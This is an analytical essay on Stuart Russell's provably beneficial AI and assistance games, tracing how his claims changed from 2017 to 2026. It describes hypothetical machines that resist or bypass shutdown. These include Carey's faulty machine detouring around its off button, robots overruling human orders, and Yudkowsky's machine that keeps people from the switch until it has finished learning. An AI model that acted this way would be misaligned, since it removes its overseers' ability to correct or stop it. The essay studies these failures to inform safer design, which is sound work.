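# Do later statements of provably beneficial AI concede the objections to assistance games?

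## What did provably beneficial AI promise, and on what assumptions?

Provably beneficial AI is a research program that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, developed from the mid-2010s and set out for general readers in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Its central proposal is that designers should stop giving machines fixed goals and instead build machines whose only task is to serve human preferences. These machines start out uncertain what the preferences are and learn about them from what people do. The program is called "provably" beneficial because Russell and his collaborators model the relation between a person and such a machine as a game, solve it, and prove theorems about the solution. In January 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave Russell a prize for this work, and in its announcement AAAI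 (2025) named as the key result that "assistance game solvers are provably beneficial to humans".

Critics have raised three objections to assistance games. A machine designed this way may still resist shutdown if its model of people is wrong. It cannot work out people's preferences from their behaviour without a correct account of how they make mistakes. Preferences also change with experience, and the machine can change them. Whether Russell and his collaborators have since answered these objections or conceded them depends on what the original theorems showed and under what assumptions.

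### The standard model

Russell uses the term *standard model* for AI built to optimise a fixed objective that its designers assume they know. For example, people give a route-finding program a destination and a cost for each road, and it finds the path with the lowest total cost. They give a reinforcement learning system a reward, a number that scores each step, and it learns whatever behaviour earns the highest total over time. Russell (2022) points out in *If We Succeed* that fields outside AI follow the same pattern, with control theorists minimising costs and economists maximising welfare.

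Russell argues that outside board games, nobody can write the objective down completely and correctly. Sometimes the result is merely annoying. Dorsa Sadigh, a Stanford roboticist, told Quanta Magazine about getting stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stopped to avoid touching a moving object, which might have been a plastic bag in the wind. Russell's favourite example is worse. Social media companies set their recommendation systems to maximise clicks, and he argues that these systems can raise their score by making users more predictable as well as by finding what users like.

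A second problem is that a capable machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, even if no programmer gives it a survival instinct, because it achieves nothing when it is off. Russell's slogan for this is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Russell calls the standard model of AI "a mistake", despite its achievements, and traces the mistake to a definition. People count as intelligent insofar as their actions further their own objectives, which is reasonable, since people are entitled to objectives. Researchers then applied the same definition to machines. In his lecture slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell proposes judging machines instead by how far their actions further *our* objectives.

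### Three principles

*Human Compatible* turns that standard into three principles, which Russell repeats in his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's "only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences", so it has no interests of its own, not even in staying switched on. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour, which Russell interprets broadly, counting commands, requests, permissions, inaction, artifacts and social structures as evidence.

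Provably beneficial AI is unusual in making the machine uncertain about its objective. AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that machines are uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of their actions, yet most went on assuming perfect knowledge of the objective. The technical reason was that a machine that can never learn more about its objective will behave the same if it optimises the average of all the candidates. Russell replies that this no longer holds when the machine can get more evidence, because it may do better to find out what someone prefers before it acts.

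In the slides, Russell uses a request for coffee to argue that a machine this uncertain can still act. The request is evidence that coffee is worth more to the person than the machine's starting estimate implied. The machine doesn't need to know the value of everything else in the house, provided it leaves everything else alone. Russell reasons that this is usually safe because people have already arranged the world roughly to suit themselves.

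### The assistance game

An *assistance game* expresses the three principles mathematically as a game in which a machine must maximise a human's reward function that only the human knows. It was first called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, or CIRL. Plain inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell introduced in 1998, watches someone act and infers which reward function would explain the behaviour. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues identified two flaws in using this method to build helpful machines. First, a robot that adopted its owner's reward function as its own would want coffee for itself in the morning. Second, the method assumes that the person acts as if no robot were there, but a person who knows that a robot is learning from her will slow down, explain and demonstrate.

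The formal game has two players, the human and the machine. It specifies the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions, and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count. The reward at each step depends on the state, both actions and a fixed parameter θ, which stands in for everything the human cares about. Play begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ, and only the human observes θ. At every step, both players see the state, act, see what the other did, and collect the same reward.

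The machine's *prior* is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible reward functions before it sees any evidence. In the basic game, the human knows the prior too. The machine updates these probabilities as the human acts, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that it can play optimally using only the current state and its current probabilities. The prior matters a great deal because Bayesian updating can never raise a probability of zero. The *support* of the prior is the set of reward functions with probabilities above zero. If the true reward function is outside the support, its probability stays at zero whatever the human does.

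A toy example from the paper, with prices added in Russell's slides, shows why the two-player setting matters. The human can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the machine can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. She values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51, but the machine starts with no information about their relative value to her. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.02. If she does the same here and the machine interprets it as the choice of someone working alone, it learns only that she prefers staples by some margin. It makes 90 staples, and the total is $46.92. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up two cents, but the machine infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. She teaches the machine because both players collect the same reward, not because the game instructs her to.

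### The off-switch game, with numbers

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game*. In the *off-switch game*, the simplest assistance game about shutdown, a machine is considering one action and has three options. It can act at once, which bypasses the human and stands for disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, for a value of 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the machine off. The human knows what the action is worth to her, while the machine has only a prior over that value.

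In *Human Compatible*, Russell gives the example of an assistant program deciding whether to book Alice into an expensive hotel. The philosopher Neth (2025) goes through the same example in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, a critique of the result. The program's prior over the value of the booking is uniform from −40 to +60. The average is 10, so if the only choices are booking and doing nothing, it books. If it can also ask Alice, it expects her to approve with probability 0.6, because 60 of the 100 points in the range are positive, and the bookings she approves have an average value of 30. If she refuses, the value is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, compared with 10 for booking without asking.

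The extra 8 comes from the bad bookings that Alice stops. Negative values have probability 0.4 and average −20, so booking without asking would lose 0.4 × 20 = 8 on average from these cases. The general theorem assumes that the human is rational, meaning that she allows the action whenever its value to her is zero or more and blocks it otherwise. Asking her then improves on the best the machine could do without her by the smaller of what the good cases add to the average (18 here) and what the bad ones subtract from it (8 here). Neither amount can be negative, so asking never does worse, and it does strictly better if the prior gives some probability to both good and bad values.

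Changing one ingredient at a time shows where the gain comes from.

| Prior on the value of booking | How Alice decides | Book now | Ask first | Gain from asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even from −40 to 60 | Rationally | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Even from −10 to 90 | Rationally | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| Certain it is 10 | Rationally | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Even from −40 to 60 | By tossing a coin | 10 | 5 | −5 |

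If the program has no uncertainty, it gains nothing by asking, since Alice has nothing to tell it. If she answers by tossing a coin, asking halves the expected 10. If she answers wrongly with a fixed probability p, however much is at stake, asking is worth 18 − 26p, so the program does better to book without her once she errs more than about 31 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude more generally that the incentive to defer comes from uncertainty about the human's preferences together with the assumption that the human chooses well according to them. Their example of a case where that assumption fails is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

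They compare the theorem to an older result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Alice's answer gives the machine information about whether the booking's value is above or below zero. The comparison also explains why the machine has no similar reason to accept a shutdown by lightning, since a lightning strike carries no information about whether the action was good.

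An overconfident machine is hard to correct, but making a machine as uncertain as possible would make it less useful. In the same paper's simulations, where the evidence about the customer's preference is noisy, the machine produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants. Raising its uncertainty further strengthens its incentive to wait but lowers that value, and the loss is steeper when the machine has more actions to choose from.

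### Corrigibility

Accepting an off switch is one part of a wider property. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, most of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists outside correction. They list four conditions as a minimum:

- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
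- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the breakage.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down even while it modifies itself or builds new systems, which means that any agent it creates must be corrigible too.

The off-switch theorem covers turning the machine off, but only in a single decision. The game includes no broken off switches or successor machines. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nonetheless presented their approach as a natural source of corrigible incentives.

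A year before the first assistance-game paper, Soares and colleagues considered uncertainty about the objective and doubted that it would be enough. They imagine programmers who tell a machine to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction, leave it uncertain what produces satisfaction, and count on being able to complain if it misbehaves. The machine would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. It is uncertain about what produces satisfaction, but not about whether satisfaction is the right goal. An error in the model a machine reasons with is called *misspecification*, and the clearest example is a prior that leaves out the true reward function.

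### What the result assumes

Five assumptions about the situation stand behind Alice's 8 points.

The argument also assumes that the program's prior includes the true value. Suppose the booking is really worth −30 to Alice but the prior runs only from 5 to 60. The program then assigns zero probability to her having a good reason to refuse, so it expects no gain from asking and will book without asking if asking is even slightly inconvenient. Russell similarly qualifies the wider claim that a machine solving an assistance game has non-negative value to people, saying that it holds under assumptions about the support and bias of the prior.

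The human chooses well. The coin toss and the 31 per cent threshold show how the answer flips when she does not.

The basic assistance game assumes that both players observe the whole state of the world. If only the program knows about the building site next to the hotel, Alice's approval no longer separates good bookings from bad ones. It also matters whether the machine knows what she has seen. *Human Control* (2023), a formal study of when an agent stays under a person's control, gives a set of conditions under which a CIRL agent accepts shutdown, including that the agent knows what the human has observed.

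In an assistance game, Alice's preferences, θ, are set at the start and do not change. If the way the program asks its question changes what Alice wants, her answer no longer reflects the preferences the program was meant to serve.

The theorem that the machine always prefers to ask assumes that asking does not reduce the payoff. In the hotel example, the program should book without asking if consulting Alice would reduce the expected payoff by more than 8 points, perhaps because the room may be taken while she is in a meeting. With the prior that runs from −10 to 90, any reduction above half a point is enough, so the preference for asking can be very weak even when the theorem holds.

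Neth adds the assumptions that the machine maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its probabilities correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left misspecification to future work and named another limit of their model, that the human's decision about the switch is the machine's only source of information. They noted that a machine with another source might do best to disable the switch, learn from that source, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

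The objection about shutdown is that designers cannot count on the prior to include the truth. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed cases in which an error in the reward function removes the machine's incentive to follow a shutdown command. The objection about human irrationality is that people do not choose well enough for a machine to take their choices at face value. The objection about changing preferences is that θ does not stay fixed, and that the machine itself may change it. None of the three objections names limits on what the human sees or the drawbacks of asking, but either can lead a machine to act instead of asking, so both bear on shutdown.

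## How has the claim of provable benefit been worded since 2019?

Russell had already made several admissions in *Human Compatible*, so those can't count as later concessions. In a passage on mathematical guarantees, he warns that a proof about the real world needs axioms that hold in the real world. Otherwise, he writes, "you've proved something about an imaginary world".

He gives the example of engineers, who often calculate the forces in a structure as if its beams were perfectly rigid, though no beam is. This works when the calculated forces would bend a real steel beam only slightly. Engineers keep removing unrealistic assumptions until they are fairly confident in the rest, and then they test the structure, although a successful test proves nothing about other circumstances. He also mentions side-channel attacks on encryption, which get around a sound proof by exploiting something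 it left out, such as a device's power use.

Russell then sketches the theorem he would eventually like to have. It would assume a machine with known components, connected to each other and to the environment in known ways, with learning algorithms that optimise known internal rewards, plus some further conditions. It would then show that, with very high probability, the machine's behaviour is worth very nearly as much to humans as the best behaviour possible for any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities. The result should hold however intelligent the components become. Russell doesn't ask for optimal behaviour, which is almost certainly too hard to compute, and he admits that researchers are still far from such a proof for highly intelligent machines in the real world.

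The book also deals with wrong priors. Russell advises designers to make sure the true preferences are among those the machine considers possible, and to let it add features of the world that it didn't know about at the start. He leaves largely unspecified how a machine would add them. The advice would be pointless if the guarantee held without it, so he was already granting that a bad enough prior breaks the guarantee.

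### From a "desired theorem" to "certain assumptions"

Before the book, Russell used both weaker and stronger wording. In slides hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2017), he proposed defining a formal problem, assuming that a machine solves it arbitrarily well, and proving that people benefit. He called this a "desired theorem: The human is provably better off with the robot", and planned to move the framework "gradually towards reality". His slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019) omit the word "desired" and list two theorems under a diagram of the off-switch game. One is that the robot has "a positive incentive to allow itself to be switched off", and the other reads, in full, "robot is provably beneficial".

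The shutdown theorem reappeared with the word "positive" in the slides for UC Berkeley's introductory AI course in spring 2021, the year after Russell and Peter Norvig published the fourth edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. That wording overstates the mathematics. Alice's booking program gained nothing by asking when it was certain of the booking's value, and expected to lose 5 points when she answered by tossing a coin. A slide on provably beneficial AI in the same lecture says that smarter AI leads to better outcomes. That is true if the machine's model is right, but if the prior leaves out Alice's real reason for refusing, a smarter program will book the wrong hotel faster.

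Russell worded the claim more carefully in *If We Succeed*. "Under certain assumptions about the support and bias of the robot's prior", he wrote, one can show that a machine solving an assistance game has "nonnegative value to humans". He also changed his description of the shutdown incentive from "positive" to "nonnegative". *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* contains almost the same sentences.

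"Nonnegative value" is a modest promise, since a machine that does nothing also meets it. The promise holds because both players collect the same reward, and the machine can always do nothing while the human acts as if she were alone. Their best joint strategy cannot score lower than that. In the paperclip game it scores far higher, $51.00 against the $1.02 she would make by herself. But "best" here means best on average according to the prior, so the guarantee depends on the prior's support and bias.

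Russell doesn't define bias in the essay, but the natural reading is that a biased prior may give the truth some probability, as the support condition requires, but too little. A simplified version of the hotel example shows how this can harm the user. Suppose that every booking is worth either 30 or −20 points to Alice, that only 30 per cent of them are good, and that asking her takes time worth 2 points. If the program's prior matches the 30 per cent figure, it expects −5 from booking without asking and 0.3 × 30 − 2 = 7 from asking, so it asks. If its prior is instead that 95 per cent are good, it expects 27.5 from booking without asking and 26.5 from asking, so it books, and Alice loses 5 points on average. She would be better off without the program, although its prior never ruled out a bad booking.

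A small bias can be more tolerable than giving zero probability to something that can happen. If 85 per cent of the bookings had in fact been good, the same overconfident program would have left Alice only one point worse off than if it had asked. It can also recover, because it lowers its estimate as her complaints come in and starts to ask once the estimate falls below 90 per cent. A program that gives bad bookings zero probability can't recover like this.

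In the essay, Russell writes that a machine uncertain about human preferences has a nonnegative incentive to let people switch it off, but he omits the condition that those people must choose well. The claim is false if the person decides by tossing a coin. Russell knew of the condition, because he discusses human irrationality among the open problems soon afterwards, and an endnote cites the off-switch paper, where the condition appears.

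In the same essay he uses "provably beneficial" to describe systems that don't exist yet. He writes that uncertainty about objectives is "crucial" to building them, which implies that it is necessary but not that it is sufficient. Near the end he asks readers to assume "for the sake of argument" that researchers have overcome all the obstacles, and only then considers whether provably beneficial AI would bring a golden age.

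Russell's interviews from this period add little to the theorem, though one bears on its premises. In an autumn 2022 interview carried by Pocketmags, he said that the machine's uncertainty about human objectives "is permanent". If so, the machine always has more to learn from people. But this is a claim about people and how designers build the machine. It doesn't follow from the off-switch theorem, in which a sufficiently informed machine gains nothing by asking. A year later, Russell told TIME that general-purpose AI now seemed much more likely to arrive before anyone worked out how to make it safe, which suggests he didn't think the theorems had settled the matter.

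In *AI*, a talk at a meeting of safety researchers, Russell (2024) said he had spent the previous decade looking for a mathematically defined problem such that people are guaranteed to be happy with the result, no matter how well the machine solves it. He offered the assistance game as an answer, but hedged the claim that the humans will be happy with "you hope, and I think under certain assumptions we can prove". He didn't list the assumptions. He described new ways for the game to go wrong when the players see only part of the situation, and said that the "sub rationality" of real people and the changeability of their preferences still needed work. He also hoped for a result showing that many machines playing the game won't get in each other's way, which "we haven't really formulated and proved yet". He told the audience that "we are not ready" to ask people to swap ChatGPT for an assistance-game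 solver.

The 2024 sentence is looser than the 2022 one in both its conditions and its promise. "Certain assumptions" is less specific than "support and bias", so a critic has less to check, and being happy with the result is a stronger promise than getting nonnegative value from it. The table shows how the promise and its conditions changed.

| Date | Where | What people are promised | Condition attached |
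| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2017 | Slides, Future of Life Institute | To be "provably better off with the robot" | Still a "desired theorem" |
| Early 2019 | Slides, Future of Life Institute | A robot that "is provably beneficial" | None on the slide |
| October 2019 | *Human Compatible* | Behaviour very close in value to the best possible | Very high probability, known components, further conditions; a long way off |
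| 2022 | Essay, Russell | "Nonnegative value" | Support and bias of the prior |
| July 2024 | Talk, Russell | To be "happy with the result" | "Certain assumptions", without a list |

Others sometimes leave the conditions out altogether, as AAAI did when it announced Russell's prize in January 2025.

In the interviews of 2026 Russell talks mostly about control and regulation. In Hindustan Times' *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*, he says that nobody knows how to control systems more intelligent than people. His October remarks sound most like a concession. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reports at second hand that he called perfect alignment an unattainable goal and regretted having introduced the term "alignment" in 2014. But he was describing machines that know exactly what people want. He never proposed such machines,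 and the second principle of his program has the machine start out uncertain of this. In ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, an Estonian interview, he still recommends that design, describing AI that is never entirely sure of its objective as a remedy for chatbots that tell users what they want to hear.

### What "provable" refers to

Part of the difficulty in comparing these statements is that Russell uses "provable" for at least three things, which need different evidence.

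One version of the claim is a theorem about an idealised game. Examples are the off-switch result and the 2022 sentence about nonnegative value. The proof covers any machine that solves the game exactly, and a critic can challenge it only by finding a mistake or by arguing that real people and machines don't meet its assumptions.

To show that a system is safe by construction, the proof has to cover what engineers build, including its algorithms and their approximations. The theorem sketched in *Human Compatible*, with its list of components and connections, was already of this kind. In the 2024 talk, Russell told researchers to stop treating AI as an alien spaceship that somebody else delivers and they have to make safe. If they build the system correctly, he said, "we don't have to do any testing". That goes further than the book, in which engineers still test what they have proved. He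 gave two examples that don't depend on learning human preferences. "Well-founded AI" consists of parts that its designers understand, combined in ways that they also understand. A "formal oracle" only picks the next mathematically correct step in a piece of reasoning, so it can only derive true consequences from what people give it. He thought oracles would be reasonably easy to prove safe.

Proof can also mean something a developer must provide before release. Russell said in the same talk that he does not demand a proof of safety in general because "safe is too general a property to define". He instead asks developers to show that their systems will not cross particular red lines. This is a looser sense of "proof", since he compares the duty with the rules for medicines and aircraft, and regulators approve medicines based on clinical trials.

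Russell's emphasis among these meanings changed over time. In 2017 and 2019 his slides concerned a machine that solves a formal problem, and in 2022 the guarantee was still a theorem about a game. He already connected it with regulation in *If We Succeed*, where researchers would agree on designs for provably beneficial AI so that policymakers had something concrete to regulate. By 2024 all three meanings appeared in a single talk. In 2026 he emphasizes the duty on developers, and the standard of evidence becomes less mathematical. In Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*, he says that companies must show that a product is safe before they release it, as with nuclear power and air travel. InternetUA reports that he called for compulsory state certification and compared AI models with airliners, which need lengthy trials before they may fly.

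The theorem still holds for its game, as it did in 2016, and none of this withdraws it. But Russell now asks audiences to rely on something else, and a developer could meet the 2026 demand without knowing about assistance games.

### Four verdicts, and how to read silence

The next sections judge what became of each objection. They use four verdicts:

- *Answered* requires a theorem, an algorithm or an experiment that includes the difficulty and in which the machine still serves the human well. A proof that assumes a correct prior doesn't answer an objection about incorrect ones.
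- *Conceded* requires a statement or result after *Human Compatible* in which Russell or a collaborator accepts that the guarantee fails in the way the critic described, and which goes beyond what the book had granted.
- *Left as an open problem* requires them to name the difficulty as unsolved while still treating a solution as part of the program.
- *Dropped* requires evidence that they knew of the objection and kept making the claim it threatens, but stopped dealing with it where a technical reader would expect to find it.

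By these standards, the 2022 clause about the support of the prior is not a concession, because the book had already advised designers to include the true preferences in the prior.

It is usually easy to show that someone knew of an objection. For instance, when Russell discussed the book on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* in 2019, the episode's references included a paper arguing that nobody can infer an irrational agent's preferences from its behaviour by favouring the simplest explanation. Ignorance therefore can't explain later silence about that problem.

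Omissions are harder to interpret. Russell's essays *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* and *If We Succeed* are nearly identical, but the first leaves human irrationality out of its open problems while the second gives it two paragraphs. The omission doesn't show that he had dropped the subject, because he writes in that shorter essay that the open problems are too many to list, and he picks out the ones most relevant to moral philosophy and the social sciences. An omission from a short talk is even weaker evidence, and Russell tells the 2024 audience that he is "going to skip over the other things". In newspaper interviews, an editor may cut a condition that the speaker included.

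A technical paper is different because its theorem holds only under its stated assumptions. If a paper proves that a machine will defer to people but neither assumes a correct prior nor examines an incorrect one, the proof is flawed. If it assumes a correct prior and never mentions what happens otherwise, the omission counts towards *dropped*, especially if successive papers do the same. Leaving out shutdown doesn't count towards *dropped* when a paper addresses a separate question, such as how to solve the game with less computation.

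## Does the machine still accept shutdown when its model is wrong?

A booking program whose prior leaves out Alice's reasons to refuse expects to gain nothing by asking her, so even a small delay is enough to make it book without asking. Suppose it believes the booking is worth between 10 and 60 points to her, with every value equally likely. It expects 35 points from booking at once. Asking first would also yield 35, because it expects her to agree, but if asking takes time worth 2 points, that falls to 33, so the program books. If the true value is −40, Alice loses 40 points, when she would have lost only 2 had the program asked.

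The off-switch theorem survives this example, because it promises a positive gain only when the prior includes bad outcomes too.

Alice can't easily correct the program, either. Suppose she sees it about to book and shouts "no". If the program assumes that she never errs, it gave her "no" a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule gives no answer. If it assumes that she sometimes errs, it treats her "no" as a mistake. When the assumed error rate is 1 per cent whatever is at stake, her "no" is equally likely at every value from 10 to 60, so the program's estimate doesn't change. When the program assumes that she errs more often if less is at stake, its estimate moves towards 10 but never below it.

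### Carey's faulty machine

Carey's 2017 paper, revised in 2018, presents a set of small games built around this kind of error. He was then an assistant research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

At each step of his games, a human recommends an action, and the machine sees the recommendation and does whatever it judges best. It knows her reward function except for one number, θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. It can take a safe route worth 1 point or a risky route worth 2 − 52θ, which gains 2 points if θ is 0 and loses 50 if θ is 1. Only the human knows θ, so a machine that works properly has good reason to follow her advice.

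One machine in ten has a sign error in the formula that converts θ into points. It values the risky route at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both values beat the safe route, so nothing the human tells it about θ changes its choice. Its probabilities for θ are correct, but it assigns zero probability to the formula being wrong.

For each game, Carey asks whether the human has any strategy with a positive expected total. Without a shutdown button she has none. The machine is faulty and θ is 1 in 5 per cent of plays, and she then loses 50 points, which lowers the average by 2.5. No other outcome gives her more than 2 points. Even if she gives perfect advice, her average is −1.05.

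Carey then adds a button to the risky route, where the human can tell the machine to shut down for 0 points. The faulty machine expects 2 or 54 points from carrying on, so it ignores her. He therefore hard-codes the machine to shut down when she tells it to, whatever it expects. She can now come out ahead by recommending the safe route, which a working machine takes, and shutting down any machine that reaches the button anyway. That earns 1 point in nine games out of ten and 0 in the tenth.

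The hard-coding stops helping once the machine finds a route to the risky payoff that bypasses the button. Carey's machine assumes that the human acts at random less than 1 per cent of the time, so she might press the button by mistake. The route removes that risk, which gives the machine enough reason to take it.

Carey tries two repairs. In one, he gives the machine 100 points for shutting down. The faulty machine then shuts down, but so does the working one, and the human gets nothing from either. The other repair uses *utility indifference*, an idea from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, which gives the machine as many points for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on. Once the machine reaches the button, it expects the same reward whether or not the human presses it, so the outcome depends on whether it goes to the button. If going around the button loses the machine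 0.01 points, the faulty machine goes to the button and accepts shutdown. If going around gains it 0.01 points, perhaps because it can reuse the button's hardware for something else, it avoids the button, and the human may lose 50 points.

Carey judges the results against the corrigibility conditions of Soares and colleagues, which he restates as incentives. One is that the machine should have no incentive to press its own button. The detour also violates the condition on sub-agents, because it can represent a machine removing the parts of itself that respond to the button.

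| Version of the game | What the faulty machine does | Best average for the human | Condition that fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The button only gives advice | Ignores it | Negative | Shut down when told |
| Hard-coded response | Shuts down | At least 0.9 | None |
| Hard-coded, with a detour | Takes the detour | Negative | Don't prevent pressing; sub-agents obey |
| 100 points for shutting down | Shuts down, as the working machine does | 0 | Don't press your own button |
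| Indifference, detour costs 0.01 | Shuts down | At least 0.9 | None |
| Indifference, detour earns 0.01 | Takes the detour | Negative | Don't prevent pressing; sub-agents obey |

The negative totals depend on the numbers Carey chose. With the same payoffs, if fewer than about 6 per cent of machines had the sign error, the human would come out ahead on average even with a button that the faulty machines ignore. But however rare the faulty machines are, they ignore the button in every game. The scenarios show that an assistance-game machine with an error in its model can resist shutdown, but they can't show how often designers will make such errors.

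Carey argues separately that designers will have to rely on many heuristics and approximations, because Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable. To keep the guarantee, they would have to implement all of these without bugs and choose them so that the machine can still learn whatever turns out to matter later. He adds that, with trivial changes to the games, an erroneous prior would cause the same trouble as the sign error, and that a bad discount rate would cause related problems. He concludes that unless designers get all of this right, the off-switch theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button", which people want for when the other assurances have failed.

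### One small module

He instead proposes a small, simple module that watches for shutdown commands and can override everything else, so that shutdown depends on as little as possible. Ideally, engineers could rigorously verify its code. The rest of the machine should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it. This should all hold despite a broad range of errors in the reward function, the prior and the list of available actions.

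Carey thought it "quite feasible" to describe such a system within the assistance-game framework, but he didn't do so, and his games illustrate the hard part, which is ensuring that the machine doesn't bypass the hard-coded response. In the version with a detour, that response has no bug, but it never runs because the machine never goes where the button is. Engineers could prove that the module's code is correct and still not know whether the rest of the machine has a reason to bypass it, since that reason comes from a reward function that may be wrong.

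So the designers' task changes from getting one reward function exactly right to ruling out a particular incentive across many wrong ones. That may well be easier, since nobody has to know what people want. But Carey's attempt with utility indifference failed because of a difference of 0.02 points. He also considered keeping the machine exactly indifferent at all times and letting the human break the ties. The machine would then defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, which he says defeats the purpose of giving it any autonomy. He left the problem unresolved. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced his results, draws the general lesson that even a system that learns its utility function needs further lines of defence.

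### A robot that learns which orders to ignore

Before Carey's paper appeared, Russell had co-written *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), a study of the same weakness. It examines how often a robot should follow orders from a person who sometimes gives bad ones.

In Milli and colleagues' model, a human orders one of several actions in each round, and the robot can carry out the order or do something else. Every action has numerical features. If the action is booking a hotel, these might be the price, the distance from the meeting and the noise at night. The human's reward is a weighted sum of the features. She knows the weights, and the robot estimates them from her orders. She is *noisily rational*, meaning she makes mistakes but orders better actions more often than worse ones. Milli and colleagues tracked the robot's *obedience*, the probability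 that it does as told, and its *autonomy advantage*, the extra reward it earns compared with a robot that follows every order. Their simulations used 10 actions and 10 features and drew the weights at random.

When the robot's model is right, the case for disobedience is strong. The best possible robot never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one, and unless the human is perfectly rational, it does better by sometimes disobeying. As it learns the weights, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are actually best. The robot has more to gain in the long run from a human who makes more errors, but her noisier orders also slow its learning.

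Milli and colleagues call it "almost certain" that a robot's models of things as complex as human preferences and behaviour will be incorrect. They warn of disastrous effects if the true preferences aren't among those the robot considers. The autonomy advantage can become what they call "rebellion regret".

A robot that acts on an estimate of the weights will carry out an order only if some set of weights would make that action the best one. Milli and colleagues give the example of three actions with features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights make the middle action better than both of the others, so the robot never follows an order to take it. They don't connect this with shutdown, but switching off is worth exactly 0 in the off-switch game, so it could easily be the middle action, and the robot would then ignore an order to stop.

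They then tested particular errors in the robot's model. If the model lacks some of the features the human cares about, the robot obeys less than it should and can earn less than a blindly obedient robot would. For example, if Alice refuses hotels because of noise and the program's model covers only price and distance, it will attribute her refusals to mistakes or odd views about price, and so overrule her. Irrelevant extra features do much less harm. They make the robot more obedient than it would be with the true model, but it still ends up with the largest possible advantage. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err towards the more complex model.

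A wrong estimate of how noisy, or error-prone, the human is can be harmless, depending on the robot's method. A robot that uses *maximum likelihood* picks the weights that make her orders most probable and ignores the prior. If it thinks she is twice as noisy as she is, all its estimated weights double, which leaves its ranking of actions unchanged. The "optimal" robot averages over all the possible weights according to their probabilities. A wrong estimate can change its ranking, because the estimate determines how far her orders outweigh its prior.

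Maximum likelihood also gives the robot a way to detect that it has the wrong features. A robot using this method obeys a person's first order whenever any weights could justify it. So Milli and colleagues had it obey ten orders unconditionally and, for each one, check whether a model fitted to that order alone would have chosen the same action. With the right features, the actions should nearly always match, so if they differ too often, the robot gives up on its model and obeys from then on. In simulation, this robot did better than the version without this check when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

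Carey replied by describing an error that the test misses. Suppose the human always orders a good action rather than a bad one, but the robot's model treats the two as a single action, and the robot always performs the bad one. The robot appears to predict her orders perfectly, so it passes the test and goes on doing harm. If the good action is shutting down, the robot permanently ignores shutdown orders and still passes. Milli and colleagues offered the test only as a start, and they noted that real people aren't noisily rational.

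The advice in "Should Robots Be Obedient?" (2017) is that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but that until then it is crucial that they err on the side of obedience. This matters for judging Russell's later statements, because two years before *Human Compatible* he had already co-written this paper, which accepted that a wrong model makes a robot too disobedient.

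### Fully updated deference

Even the robot with the right model becomes less obedient as it learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI based an objection on this, called *fully updated deference*. A machine that is uncertain about human preferences defers because people know something it doesn't, and it loses that reason once it has learned everything it can from them. A capable machine can foresee this, which gives it a reason to avoid shutdown now so that it can finish learning and then act.

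In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Scott Alexander explains the objection with a machine that considers it equally likely that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, a programmer lunges for the off switch, which rules out blue. Suppose the machine would score 100 for making the right thing and 0 for the wrong one, while people left to themselves would score 70. Guessing between red paperclips and yellow staples has an expected score of 50, as does making half of each, so the machine does better by letting itself be switched off. This is the case for deference in assistance games, and it works as long as the machine has no other options.

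In Yudkowsky's objection, the machine can also keep people away from the switch, find out which of the two remaining theories is true, and act on it. That is worth 100 minus the value lost in finding out, so the machine resists shutdown unless that loss is more than 30.

A good defense of the program is that if one of the three theories is true, the machine is right, since people end up with 100 instead of 70. They may mind losing the final decision, but a correct model would include that preference. The example is frightening because readers know that all three theories are false. The machine gave people's true preferences a prior probability of zero, and most of the problem disappears once the prior includes them. The remaining problem is wrong priors, which Carey had already described without referring to a machine that has finished learning.

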